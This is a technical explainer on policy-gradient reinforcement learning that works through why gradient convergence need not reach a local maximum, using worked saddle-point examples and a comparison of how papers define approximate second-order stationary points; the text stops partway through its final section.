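# First- and second-order stationary points in policy optimisation, and why gradient convergence does not imply a local maximum

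## What does policy optimisation maximise, and what is a stationary point?

Policy optimisation is a family of methods for training a decision-making system by trial and error. The system chooses its actions using a rule with adjustable numbers. A training program measures how much reward the rule collects, then adjusts the numbers in the direction that should increase it. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than worked answers. Engineers use them to train game-playing systems, control robots and fine-tune large language models. Much of the theory concerns where the adjustments stop. Many theorems guarantee only that they reach a stationary point, which is a setting of the numbers where the slope of the reward is zero, and other settings nearby may still give a higher reward.

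### States, actions and expected return

The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state. The probability of the new state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), depends only on the current state and action, which is why the process is called "Markov". The first state is drawn from a fixed distribution p₀.

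Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds only about 0.35. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, get the same average total by stopping the run with probability 1 − γ after every step and adding up the rewards without a discount. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

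A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy optimisation uses a policy πθ(a | s) with parameters θ, a vector of real numbers that are often the weights of a neural network. In the common softmax form, the network scores every action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two actions and one parameter, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which gives the first action probability 0.5 at θ = 0 and about 0.88 at θ = 2.

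One recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written τ. Its probability is a product with one policy factor and one environment factor per step:

pθ(τ) = p₀(s₀) · πθ(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · πθ(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The expected return is the average discounted reward over all trajectories, each weighted by this probability:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Policy optimisation maximises J(θ) over θ. If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, J lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), which limits how much training can increase it.

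### The policy gradient and its noise

The obvious way to raise J is gradient ascent: compute ∇J(θ), the vector of partial derivatives of J, and replace θ by θ + α∇J(θ) for some small step size α. The trouble is that changing θ alters what the agent does in each state and also which states it reaches, and the agent usually does not know the probabilities P that govern where it goes. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the policy gradient theorem, which gets round this:

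∇J(θ) = Σₛ dθ(s) Σₐ Qθ(s, a) ∇πθ(a | s)

Here dθ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and Qθ(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The formula contains dθ but not its derivative, so evaluating it doesn't require knowing how the visits change with the policy.

A derivation through trajectories, which the Harvard course text *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* sets out, makes it easier to see why. For any positive function p, the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Applied to pθ(τ), this turns ∇J into an average over trajectories of total reward times ∇log pθ(τ). The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and every term that comes from p₀ or P is free of θ and drops out. What remains is

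∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where R(τ) is the discounted total reward of the trajectory. The agent can sample everything inside the brackets. It plays one trajectory, multiplies the total reward by the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of its own actions, and takes the result as an estimate of ∇J. This is the REINFORCE estimator, after the class of learning rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Williams proved that the average update points exactly along the gradient when all parameters share one step size. The rule also allows a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward, which leaves the average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action taken.

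An unbiased gradient estimate can still be far from the true gradient on any single run. Consider a single decision between action A, which gives a reward of 11, and action B, which gives 10, with σ(θ) the probability of A. Then J(θ) = 10 + σ(θ), and the true slope at θ = 0 is 0.25. Each run's estimate is the reward times the slope of the log-probability, which is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the estimate is either 5.5 or −5 with equal probability. Its mean is 0.25, but its standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the slope. It takes 21² = 441 runs to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the slope. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward removes all the variance in this example, since both actions then give an estimate of exactly 0.25.

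Real tasks are not so obliging. A trajectory may contain hundreds of random actions, the estimator multiplies all of them by the same total, and the environment adds randomness of its own. Paczolay and colleagues describe the variance as bounded under standard assumptions, "albeit infamously large". In the course text's example, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. REINFORCE with one trajectory per update had found no good policy after 2,000 episodes, while a version with 20 trajectories per update came close to the maximum. (The second version also credited each action only with the rewards that came after it, so batch size probably does not explain the whole difference.)

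Sampling can introduce bias as well as noise. Practitioners cut trajectories off after a fixed number of steps, so they estimate the gradient of the truncated return rather than the gradient of J (Mu and Klabjan, 2023, *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*).

### Slope, curvature and the kinds of stationary point

Suppose now that the exact J is available, so that noise plays no part. What can its derivatives at a point θ reveal about the neighbourhood? For a small displacement δ, the second-order Taylor expansion gives

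J(θ + δ) ≈ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H is the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of J with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the second-order changes in J along them add without cross terms. The eigenvalue λ of each eigenvector is the curvature of J in that direction, with J curving upward if λ is positive and downward if it is negative. Where the gradient is zero, moving a small distance t along a unit eigenvector changes J by about ½λt². The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the strongest upward curvature in any direction.

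A local maximum is a point with no higher value of J anywhere in some small ball around it, and a local minimum is a point with no lower value in such a ball. A saddle point has zero gradient, with both higher and lower values of J arbitrarily close by. The two tests that matter for policy optimisation use only the derivatives:

- θ is a first-order stationary point (FOSP) if ∇J(θ) = 0.
- θ is a second-order stationary point (SOSP) if ∇J(θ) = 0 and λmax ≤ 0.

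Mu and Klabjan define an SOSP this way, as does *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Yang, Zheng and Pan, 2020). Algorithms only get close to such points, so theorems use approximate versions that allow a small gradient and a small positive λmax.

At every interior local maximum, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue. If the gradient were not zero, a short enough step along it would raise J. If the gradient were zero but some eigenvalue were positive, a short enough step along that eigenvector would raise J. When the parameters have limits, a maximum at a limit can have a nonzero gradient. For example, if an agent adjusts a probability p directly and J = p, the maximum is at p = 1, where the slope is 1. The softmax form has no such limits because θ can take any real value.

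A point can pass either test without being a local maximum, as functions of two variables show. All six functions below have zero gradient at the origin, so the origin is a FOSP of each.

| J(x, y) | Eigenvalues at the origin | What the origin is | SOSP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x² − y² | −2, −2 | local maximum | yes |
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | local minimum | no |
| −x² + y² | −2, 2 | strict saddle | no |
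| −x² + y³ | −2, 0 | non-strict saddle | yes |
| −x² − y⁴ | −2, 0 | local maximum | yes |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0, 0 | local minimum | yes |

The first three rows show a maximum, a minimum and a saddle, all with zero gradient, so the gradient alone cannot distinguish them. The Hessian can, but it fails to classify the origin of −x² + y³. At x = 0, that function equals 0.001 when y = 0.1 and −0.001 when y = −0.1. The origin is therefore a saddle with higher values nearby, even though the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue there. The function −x² − y⁴ has the same gradient and Hessian at the origin, but its origin is a true maximum. No procedure that uses only first and second derivatives at the point can distinguish these two cases.

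A strict saddle is a saddle point where the Hessian has at least one positive eigenvalue, like the origin of −x² + y². At a non-strict saddle, J rises only through third-order or higher terms, so the Hessian does not show which directions increase J. Much of the literature assumes that there are no non-strict saddles. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) state in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* that if all saddle points are strict, every SOSP is a local maximum. Read literally, this assumption is slightly too weak because it does not cover minima. For example, x⁴ + y⁴ has no saddle points, but its minimum is an SOSP.

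Sign conventions often cause confusion because general optimisation papers usually minimise a loss. In those papers, an SOSP has a zero gradient and a Hessian whose smallest eigenvalue is at least zero. An optimiser can leave a stationary point along a direction of "negative curvature" because the loss decreases that way. When we maximise J instead, the equivalent direction has positive curvature. Replacing J by −J converts one convention into the other.

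### How fast slope and curvature can change

Derivatives at a point say something about a neighbourhood only if they do not change too abruptly. Two constants express this. The gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, and the Hessian with constant ρ, if for all θ and θ′

‖∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖H(θ) − H(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

The norm is Euclidean length for gradients and the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue for Hessians. Notation varies between papers. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* (2023) uses ρ for the Hessian constant, while Yang and colleagues write ℓ for L and χ for ρ.

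Every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −L and L, and the constant L determines how large a gradient step can safely be. An exact step with α = 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). Because J is bounded above, the sum of these gains is finite, so the gradient must eventually become small. Most first-order guarantees rest on this argument, which does not establish what kind of point the parameters are approaching.

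The constant ρ limits how fast the curvature of J can change. At a FOSP where the Hessian has an eigenvalue λ > 0, moving a distance t along the corresponding eigenvector changes J by at least ½λt² − ⅙ρt³, which is positive when 0 < t < 3λ/ρ. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, any move shorter than 0.3 in that direction improves the policy.

For policy optimisation these constants can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues derive a valid L from the size of the rewards and the smoothness of the policy:

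L = Rmax·K/(1 − γ)² + (1 + γ)·Rmax·B²/(1 − γ)³

where B bounds the length of ∇log πθ and K bounds how fast that vector changes with θ. Setting Rmax, B and K all to 1 gives L = 2,000 for γ = 0.9 and L = 2,000,000 for γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures, and a particular task may bend far less, but they show how a longer horizon weakens what the theory can promise.

### Why the expected return is not concave

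These distinctions would not matter if J were concave, because every FOSP of a concave function is a global maximum. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. In a one-step task, the expected return is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so it is linear and therefore concave in them, though not necessarily in the policy parameters.

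In longer tasks, J is no longer linear in the action probabilities, because they multiply along a trajectory. Suppose the agent earns 1 only by choosing correctly at two successive steps, with probabilities p and q. Then J = pq. The return is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1, but at the midpoint it is 0.25, whereas a linear function would give 0.5. The Hessian with respect to p and q has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The logistic function that maps θ to probabilities adds further curvature to J.

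A non-concave objective can have bad stationary points, but it doesn't have to. If a separate logistic parameter controls each of the two choices, the partial derivatives of J = pq are p(1 − p)q and q(1 − q)p. Both are positive at every finite θ, so J has no stationary point. Rewarding the agent whenever the two choices agree, instead of only when both are correct, creates a stationary point.

Zhang and colleagues note that finding the global maximum of J is NP-hard in general, which is why convergence theorems are limited to local conditions. Sutton and colleagues claim convergence to "a locally optimal policy" in their abstract, but their theorem states that the gradient tends to zero. Zhang and colleagues object to this use of "locally optimal" in earlier convergence analyses because a gradient method may equally converge to a saddle point.

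## Why does a vanishing gradient not imply a local maximum?

The proof that gradient ascent drives the gradient to zero does not depend on what kind of point the parameters approach.

### The ascent argument

Suppose that the agent has the exact gradient and that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L. Take any displacement δ from θ. The change in J is the integral of its slope along the straight path from θ to θ + δ. At the start of the path the gradient is ∇J(θ), and at a fraction s of the way along it differs from ∇J(θ) by at most Ls‖δ‖. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives

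J(θ + δ) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·δ − (L/2)‖δ‖²

Gradient ascent sets δ = α∇J(θ). The middle term is then a gain of α‖∇J(θ)‖², and the last term is a loss of (α²L/2)‖∇J(θ)‖². If α is at most 1/L, the loss is no more than half the gain, so each update satisfies

J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) + (α/2)‖∇J(θₖ)‖²

Now add up this inequality over K updates. The intermediate values of J cancel, and no value can exceed the least upper bound J*, so

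(α/2)·(‖∇J(θ₀)‖² + … + ‖∇J(θ_K₋₁)‖²) ≤ J* − J(θ₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on K. A sum of infinitely many non-negative terms can stay below a fixed number only if the terms tend to zero, so the gradient norm tends to zero. The inequality also gives a rate, because the smallest of the K gradient norms is at most √(2(J* − J(θ₀))/(αK)).

The proof assumes that J is bounded above and that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L. This constant bounds the magnitude of the curvature regardless of its sign, so every step of the proof also holds for a path that converges to a saddle point. The conclusion also concerns only the gradient norms, so it doesn't establish whether θₖ converges.

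Sampled gradients complicate the argument but don't change its conclusion. If an estimate g has mean ∇J(θ), the average gain from a step is at least α‖∇J(θ)‖² − (α²L/2)·E‖g‖². The subtracted term no longer goes to zero with the gradient, because g stays noisy even where ∇J is zero. With a constant step size, Zhang and colleagues can therefore only bound the average squared gradient norm by a quantity proportional to α. The standard remedy is to shrink the step size over time, such as αₖ = 1/k. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, which keeps the total loss from noise finite. The step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, so the parameters can still travel any distance.

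For steps of this kind, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, proved that the gradient of a bounded objective tends to zero with probability 1, even if the variance of the noise grows with the squared gradient norm. Some earlier analyses had shown only that the gradient repeatedly becomes small, which doesn't rule out its growing again each time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's argument for small, non-random errors shows why it can't keep doing so. Each time the gradient norm rises from ε/2 to ε, the parameters must move at least ε/(2L), and the objective improves by at least some fixed amount. Because the objective is bounded, this can happen only finitely many times. They also proved that every limit point of the parameters (a point the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often) is stationary, but they did not claim that it is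 a local optimum.

### The matching task

A small task shows ascent ending at a saddle. An agent makes two binary choices, the second without sight of the first, and earns 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. It picks option 1 with probability p = σ(a) in the first choice and q = σ(b) in the second. This is a tiny case of the networks that Williams studied, in which several logistic units act at random and all receive the same reward. The expected return is the probability of agreement:

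J(a, b) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The partial derivatives of J are p(1 − p)(2q − 1) with respect to a and q(1 − q)(2p − 1) with respect to b. Because p(1 − p) is positive at every finite a, the first derivative is zero only if q = ½, which means b = 0. Similarly, the second is zero only if a = 0. The origin is therefore the only finite stationary point, and J = ½ there. The gradient vanishes because when one choice is a fair coin toss, the two choices agree half the time however the other is made, so changing a or b alone cannot improve J.

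Changing a and b by the same amount does increase the return. At the origin, the second derivatives with respect to a alone and b alone are zero, and the mixed derivative is 2p(1 − p)q(1 − q) = 1/8. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalue +1/8 in the direction (1, 1) and −1/8 in the direction (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle. The return is 0.607 at a = b = 1 and 0.393 at a = 1, b = −1.

If exact gradient ascent starts on the line b = −a, then q = 1 − p, so the two partial derivatives are equal and opposite, and every update keeps the parameters on the line. Bounding the second derivatives shows that L = ¼ is a valid constant for this task, which permits a step size of 4. The updates from a = 2, b = −2 are as follows.

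| Updates | a | b | J | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | −2.000 | 0.210 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 1.317 | −1.317 | 0.333 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.579 | −0.579 | 0.460 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.165 | −0.165 | 0.497 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.042 | −0.042 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

The return rises at every update and levels off as the gradient vanishes, as in a successful training run, but the resulting policy chooses actions by tossing two coins. The general rate guarantees a gradient norm below 0.01 within 3,950 updates. This run gets there in 8, because near the origin each update halves the distance to the saddle.

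How unlucky does a starting point have to be? Adding and subtracting the two partial derivatives gives a complete answer for this task:

- one update changes a + b by α(1 − J)(p + q − 1)
- one update changes a − b by −αJ(p − q)

Because p + q − 1 has the same sign as a + b, a + b keeps growing if it starts positive and keeps falling if it starts negative. The difference a − b shrinks towards zero, without changing sign if α is at most 4. So a run that starts with a + b > 0 can never approach the origin. Any finite limit point would have to be stationary, and the origin is the only stationary point, so the parameters must grow without bound. Since a − b stays bounded, a and b both go to +∞ and J tends to 1. If a + b < 0 at the start, both go to −∞, and J again tends to 1.

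A run reaches the saddle only if it starts on the line a + b = 0. This line has zero area in the plane, so a starting point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying on it. Noise in sampled gradients can also push a run off the line. But a run that starts close to the line can still be slow to improve. From a = 2, b = −1.999, J is 0.500 and the gradient norm is about 0.004 after 10 updates, and the run takes about 30 updates to reach J = 0.94. Stopping at the tenth update because the gradient was small would leave the coin-tossing policy in place.

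### Does the policy settle down?

In the successful runs of the matching task, the parameters never converge. Reaching the upper bound J = 1 requires agreement with probability 1, but a logistic probability never reaches 0 or 1 at a finite parameter. The return is 0.987 and the gradient norm 0.009 at a = b = 5, compared with 0.9999 and 0.00006 at a = b = 10. With α = 4, a and b grow without limit, roughly like the logarithm of 4k after k updates.

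This is compatible with the ascent proof, which shows that the squared gradient norms have a finite sum. The distance travelled depends on the norms themselves, and their sum can be infinite. If the norms are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, their squares add up to about 1.64, but the sum of the norms grows without bound. The norm in the matching task eventually falls in the same way, like 0.35/k.

Even the first-order theorem of Zhang and colleagues is too strong if read literally. They state that θₖ converges to a member of the set of stationary points, but that set can be empty. The single decision between rewards of 11 and 10 meets their conditions on rewards and policies, yet its objective, J = 10 + σ(θ), has a positive slope everywhere and so has no stationary points, although the gradient does tend to zero.

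Keeping the parameters in a bounded region does not ensure convergence either. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, "even convergence to a single limit may be hard to guarantee". *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes for Łojasiewicz-Landscapes* (Dereich and Kassing, 2024) cites a "Mexican hat" function as one counterexample for continuous gradient paths. Turned upside down for maximisation, the function has a ridge that spirals towards a circle. An ascent path along the ridge goes round infinitely often and never approaches a single point, even though its slope tends to zero.

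Such spirals cannot occur if J is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, extended a result of Łojasiewicz on continuous gradient paths to step-by-step algorithms. The central fact is an inequality that analytic functions satisfy near every stationary point θ*:

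‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ C·|J(θ) − J(θ*)|^β

for some C > 0 and some β between ½ and 1. It prevents the slope from fading too fast as J approaches its limit. To see what this achieves, follow a continuous ascent path near θ*, on which θ moves at velocity ∇J, and let D be the amount by which J still falls short of J(θ*). D shrinks at the rate ‖∇J‖², so D^(1−β) shrinks at the rate (1 − β)·D^(−β)·‖∇J‖², which by the inequality is at least (1 − β)C‖∇J‖. The speed of the path is ‖∇J‖. Its remaining length is therefore at most D^(1−β)/((1 − β)C), which is finite, and a path of finite length has an end point.

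J is analytic if there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is below 1, and the policy is a softmax over scores that are analytic in θ. Gradient ascent with exact gradients and a small constant step size then converges to a single stationary point whenever the parameters stay bounded. Dereich and Kassing prove a version of this result for noisy gradients. Their version covers step sizes proportional to 1/k^c with ⅔ < c ≤ 1, provided the noise has bounded moments of high enough order.

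The guarantee of a single limit applies at saddle points as well as at maxima. Near the saddle of the matching task, for example, J is about ½ + ab/8, and the inequality holds with β = ½ and C close to ½. Dereich and Kassing stress that the limit may be a saddle point in their setting.

### What a vanishing gradient can mean

An aiming task supplies the cases that the matching task lacks. A policy aims at a position θ on a line, and its action x lands at θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The reward, e^(−x²/2) + 3e^(−(x−10)²/2), has a low peak at 0 and a peak three times as high at 10. Averaging over the noise gives

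J(θ) = 0.71·e^(−θ²/4) + 2.12·e^(−(θ−10)²/4)

J has a local minimum between the peaks, at θ ≈ 4.76. The table also includes a lopsided matching task, in which agreement on option 1 still gives a reward of 1 but agreement on option 2 gives only 0.1. In each row, the gradient tends to zero under exact gradient ascent with a small enough step, or is zero from the start.

| Task | Start | Where ascent leads | Limit of J | Best possible J |
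|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming | θ = 8 | good maximum near 10 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Aiming | θ = 2 | poor local maximum near 0 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Aiming | θ ≈ 4.76, exactly at the minimum | stays at the minimum | 0.005 | 2.12 |
| Matching | a = 2, b = −2 | saddle at the origin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Matching | a = b = 1 | drift to infinity | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsided matching | a = b = −3 | drift to infinity | 0.1 | 1 |

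Drift to infinity can be harmless or bad. In the standard matching task, it happens as agreement on either option becomes nearly certain. In the lopsided version, an agent that starts out mostly choosing option 2 chooses it with increasing probability, and its return rises slowly from 0.093 towards 0.1. The run behaves as if it were approaching a local maximum, although there is no finite point where the Hessian would reveal one.

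Exact ascent with α ≤ 1/L can end at a local minimum only by starting there. The Lipschitz bound on the gradient implies that J rises along the whole of each step, so the points just behind the end of a step have lower values. No step can therefore land on a local minimum, which has no lower values nearby. Gradual approach is impossible too, because J would have to climb to the value at the minimum from below. A saddle does have lower points close by, and ascent can arrive through them, as it does along b = −a. (A gradient may also be tiny on a flat stretch far from any stationary point.)

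### The claim of local optimality

Researchers have often overstated these first-order results. Williams was careful in his 1992 paper, which proved nothing about where a sequence of updates ends. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues wrote in their introduction that parameters following the gradient can "usually be assured to converge to a locally optimal policy", but they omitted "usually" from their abstract.

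Sutton and colleagues' theorem shows only that the gradient tends to zero. It assumes bounded rewards, a policy with bounded second derivatives, and step sizes that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. The last sentence of the proof repeats the stronger claim, citing a proposition from a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis as assuring "convergence to a local optimum". In their 2000 paper, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis conclude only that limit points are stationary.

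In the matching task, the theorem holds but the abstract's claim of local optimality fails. The task becomes a two-step decision process if the second choice uses the same parameter b whatever the first choice was. The rewards and the second derivatives are bounded, and the update in the theorem equals the exact gradient. Starting from a = 2, b = −2, with suitably small, shrinking steps, the gradient tends to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the policy converges to the coin-tossing saddle, which is not locally optimal.

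The stronger wording spread to other publications. *Policy Gradient Methods*, an encyclopedia entry by Peters and Bagnell, calls these methods "guaranteed to converge to at least a locally optimal policy", given an unbiased gradient estimate and step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. These standard conditions for reaching a stationary point do not exclude saddles. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, on policies that take account of the average loss in the worst cases, claims convergence to "locally risk-sensitive optimal policies".

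Zhang and colleagues also object to this usage for actor-critic methods, which learn a second model, the critic, to estimate returns while the policy changes. They argue that the theory of stochastic approximation, which covers iterative updates with noisy measurements, does not show that these methods reach a local optimum from every starting point. The algorithm must start near a local optimum, and a strict Lyapunov function must exist there. For maximisation, this is a function that increases along every noise-free path except at the optimum itself. J can serve as this function near an isolated local maximum, because no other stationary point is close enough to halt the increase. A start at θ = 8 in the aiming task meets these conditions for the peak near 10, but a start at a = 2, b = −2 in the matching task does not meet them for any local maximum.

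Zhang and colleagues note that a separate line of work proves that one update improves the policy, but not where many updates lead. They use "global convergence" to mean convergence from any starting point, not convergence to a global maximum. They considered this kind of convergence to locally optimal policies an open question, "though claimed in words in some literature".

In 2020, Yang and colleagues pointed out that several published sample counts for policy gradient methods guarantee only a first-order stationary point, so an algorithm that collects that many samples may still return a saddle point or a minimum. As late as 2023, Mu and Klabjan wrote that nobody had proved that actor-critic methods converge to second-order stationary points, and that the critic's errors bias the gradient estimates such a proof would have to rely on.

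## What do approximate first- and second-order stationarity mean?

A gradient method almost never reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so theorems about finite runs allow an error of size ε. The guarantee depends on which quantity ε bounds and which point of the run must meet that bound.

### The definitions

A point θ is an ε-first-order stationary point (ε-FOSP) if ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε.

A second-order definition must also limit the upward curvature. The most general version has a separate tolerance for each quantity. A point is an (ε_g, ε_h)-approximate SOSP if

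‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε_g and λmax ≤ ε_h

Setting both tolerances to zero recovers the exact definition. Most theorems tie the second tolerance to the first, and call θ an ε-SOSP if

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λmax ≤ √(ρε)

where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, an ε-SOSP can have a gradient norm of up to 0.01 and an upward curvature of up to 0.1. The curvature tolerance shrinks more slowly than ε. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes an ε of 0.0001.

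This convention goes back to Nesterov and Polyak (2003), in *Cubic regularization of a Newton scheme and its global performance*. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, justify it on the grounds that it needs only one accuracy parameter and makes the units match. If J is in points and θ is in some unit of length, the gradient is in points per unit, the Hessian in points per unit squared and ρ in points per unit cubed. Since ε bounds the gradient, it is also in points per unit, so the square root of ρε has the same units as the Hessian.

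*Matching Complexity for Second-Order Stationary Point with Sample Reuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two tolerances separate because reducing the gradient and ruling out upward curvature take different amounts of work, and a single ε would hide this difference.

### Why the curvature tolerance is a square root

These two tolerances belong together because both tests rule out improvements of about the same size. Matching units doesn't explain the pairing.

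Suppose first that the gradient norm at θ is exactly ε. A move of length r along the gradient raises J by about εr. Now suppose instead that λmax is exactly √(ρε). A move of length r along its eigenvector, in whichever of the two directions the gradient does not oppose, raises J by at least ½√(ρε)r² − ⅙ρr³. The subtracted term again allows for changes in curvature along the way. Now set r = √(ε/ρ):

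- the gradient gives ε · √(ε/ρ) = ε^(3/2)/√ρ
- the curvature gives (½ − ⅙) · ε^(3/2)/√ρ = ε^(3/2)/(3√ρ)

The two gains differ only by a factor of three, whatever ε and ρ are. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the move has length 0.1 and the gains are 0.001 and 0.00033. (The gradient figure is a first-order estimate. If J bends sharply downward along the gradient, the real gain can be as small as ε²/(2L).)

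Other tolerances would make one test stricter than the other. For a general curvature h, the lower bound ½hr² − ⅙ρr³ is largest at r = 2h/ρ, where it equals ⅔h³/ρ². If the definition required λmax ≤ ε, then with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01 the curvature test would reject some points where the guaranteed gain is less than a millionth, while the gradient test would still accept points where a gain of a thousandth is possible. *Second-Order Stationarity with Common Random Losses* (2026) finds the same cubic scaling. For a curvature tolerance γ, its algorithm takes curvature steps of length γ/(8ρ), each of which improves the objective by order γ³/ρ² on average.

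The same calculation, run in reverse, shows that no move of length √(ε/ρ) or less from an ε-SOSP can raise J by more than (1 + ½ + ⅙) · ε^(3/2)/√ρ. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.0017. At an ε-FOSP the curvature can be as high as L, so the middle term becomes ½Lε/ρ. With L = 1 as well, the bound rises to about 0.0062. The ratio between the two bounds grows as ε shrinks, because the curvature term now falls in proportion to ε while the other terms fall as ε^(3/2).

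Restated for maximisation, one version of Nesterov and Polyak's measure of local optimality is the larger of √(‖∇J‖/ρ) and 2λmax/(3ρ), both of which are lengths in parameter space. They prove that after a step of their method, this measure is no larger than the length of the step, so a short step shows that the new point nearly passes both the first- and second-order tests. In *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025) use this result as a stopping rule and end the run once a step is no longer than ½√(ε/ρ).

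Methods that escape saddles by random moves use the same scales. *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) sets the radius of its random moves at ⅛√(ε/ρ). The algorithm in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) stops if the objective has not improved by a certain multiple of ε^(3/2)/√ρ within a set number of updates after a random move.

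### Versions in the policy optimisation papers

Theorems about policies use these definitions with differences that change what a given ε means.

Zhang and colleagues define an SOSP with two separate tolerances, but prove their theorem with these set to ε and √(ρε). Mu and Klabjan also tie both tolerances to ε in their definition, writing χ for ρ, but use other thresholds in their proof. They divide the parameter space according to whether the squared gradient norm exceeds a multiple of the step size, and whether λmax exceeds a chosen number ω. To get a result about ε-SOSPs, they need a step size below a multiple of ε²δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

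In *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization*, Khorasani and colleagues combine both tests in one number:

μ(θ) = max( ‖∇J(θ)‖^(3/2), λmax³/ρ^(3/2) )

A point is an ε-SOSP exactly when μ(θ) ≤ ε^(3/2). Dividing the two entries of μ by √ρ gives ‖∇J‖^(3/2)/√ρ and λmax³/ρ², which are the improvements derived above, up to constant factors. So μ roughly measures how much a short move could still increase J.

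The theorem, however, guarantees only that μ is below 1300ε^(3/2), which allows a gradient norm of up to 119ε and a curvature of up to 10.9√(ρε). To guarantee a true ε-SOSP, a user would have to run the algorithm with ε/119 in place of ε. The number of trajectories grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, so this change multiplies the number needed by at least about 1.7 million. The stated rate stays the same because big-O notation leaves out constant factors.

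Sun and colleagues call a point an ε-SOSP if its gradient norm is at most ε and "there exists a constant c > 0" for which the curvature is at most c√ε. Read literally, the second condition excludes no points, because every point satisfies it for a large enough c. The condition is meaningful only if c is the same for all points and all ε. Their theorem bounds the gradient norm by 6ε and the curvature by 9√(ρε), and they call the result a 6ε-SOSP. Under the coupled definition it is an 81ε-SOSP, since 9√(ρε) = √(ρ · 81ε).

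| Paper | Definition of the curvature tolerance | Gradient bound in the theorem | Curvature bound in the theorem | Which point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | separate ε_h | ε | √(ρε) | random choice among recorded iterates |
| Mu and Klabjan | √(ρε) | ε | √(ρε) | some iterate within a bounded number of updates |
| *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* | √(ρε), through μ | 119ε | 10.9√(ρε) | the algorithm's output |
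| Sun and colleagues | c√ε, c unspecified | 6ε | 9√(ρε) | the algorithm's output |

The value of ρ also varies, because each paper uses a different formula to derive a bound from the size of the rewards, the smoothness of the policy and the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and all the reward and smoothness constants set to 1, Mu and Klabjan's formula, which they take from Zhang and colleagues, gives about 4 million. The formula of Sun and colleagues gives about 8 million, and that of Khorasani and colleagues gives about 10 million for trajectories of 500 steps. At ε = 0.01, the tolerance √(ρε) is then 200, 283 and 316 respectively.

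### The tests at the matching-task saddle

The saddle of the matching task, with zero gradient and λmax = 1/8, passes the first test for every ε. It passes the second whenever √(ρε) ≥ 1/8, which means

ε ≥ 1/(64ρ)

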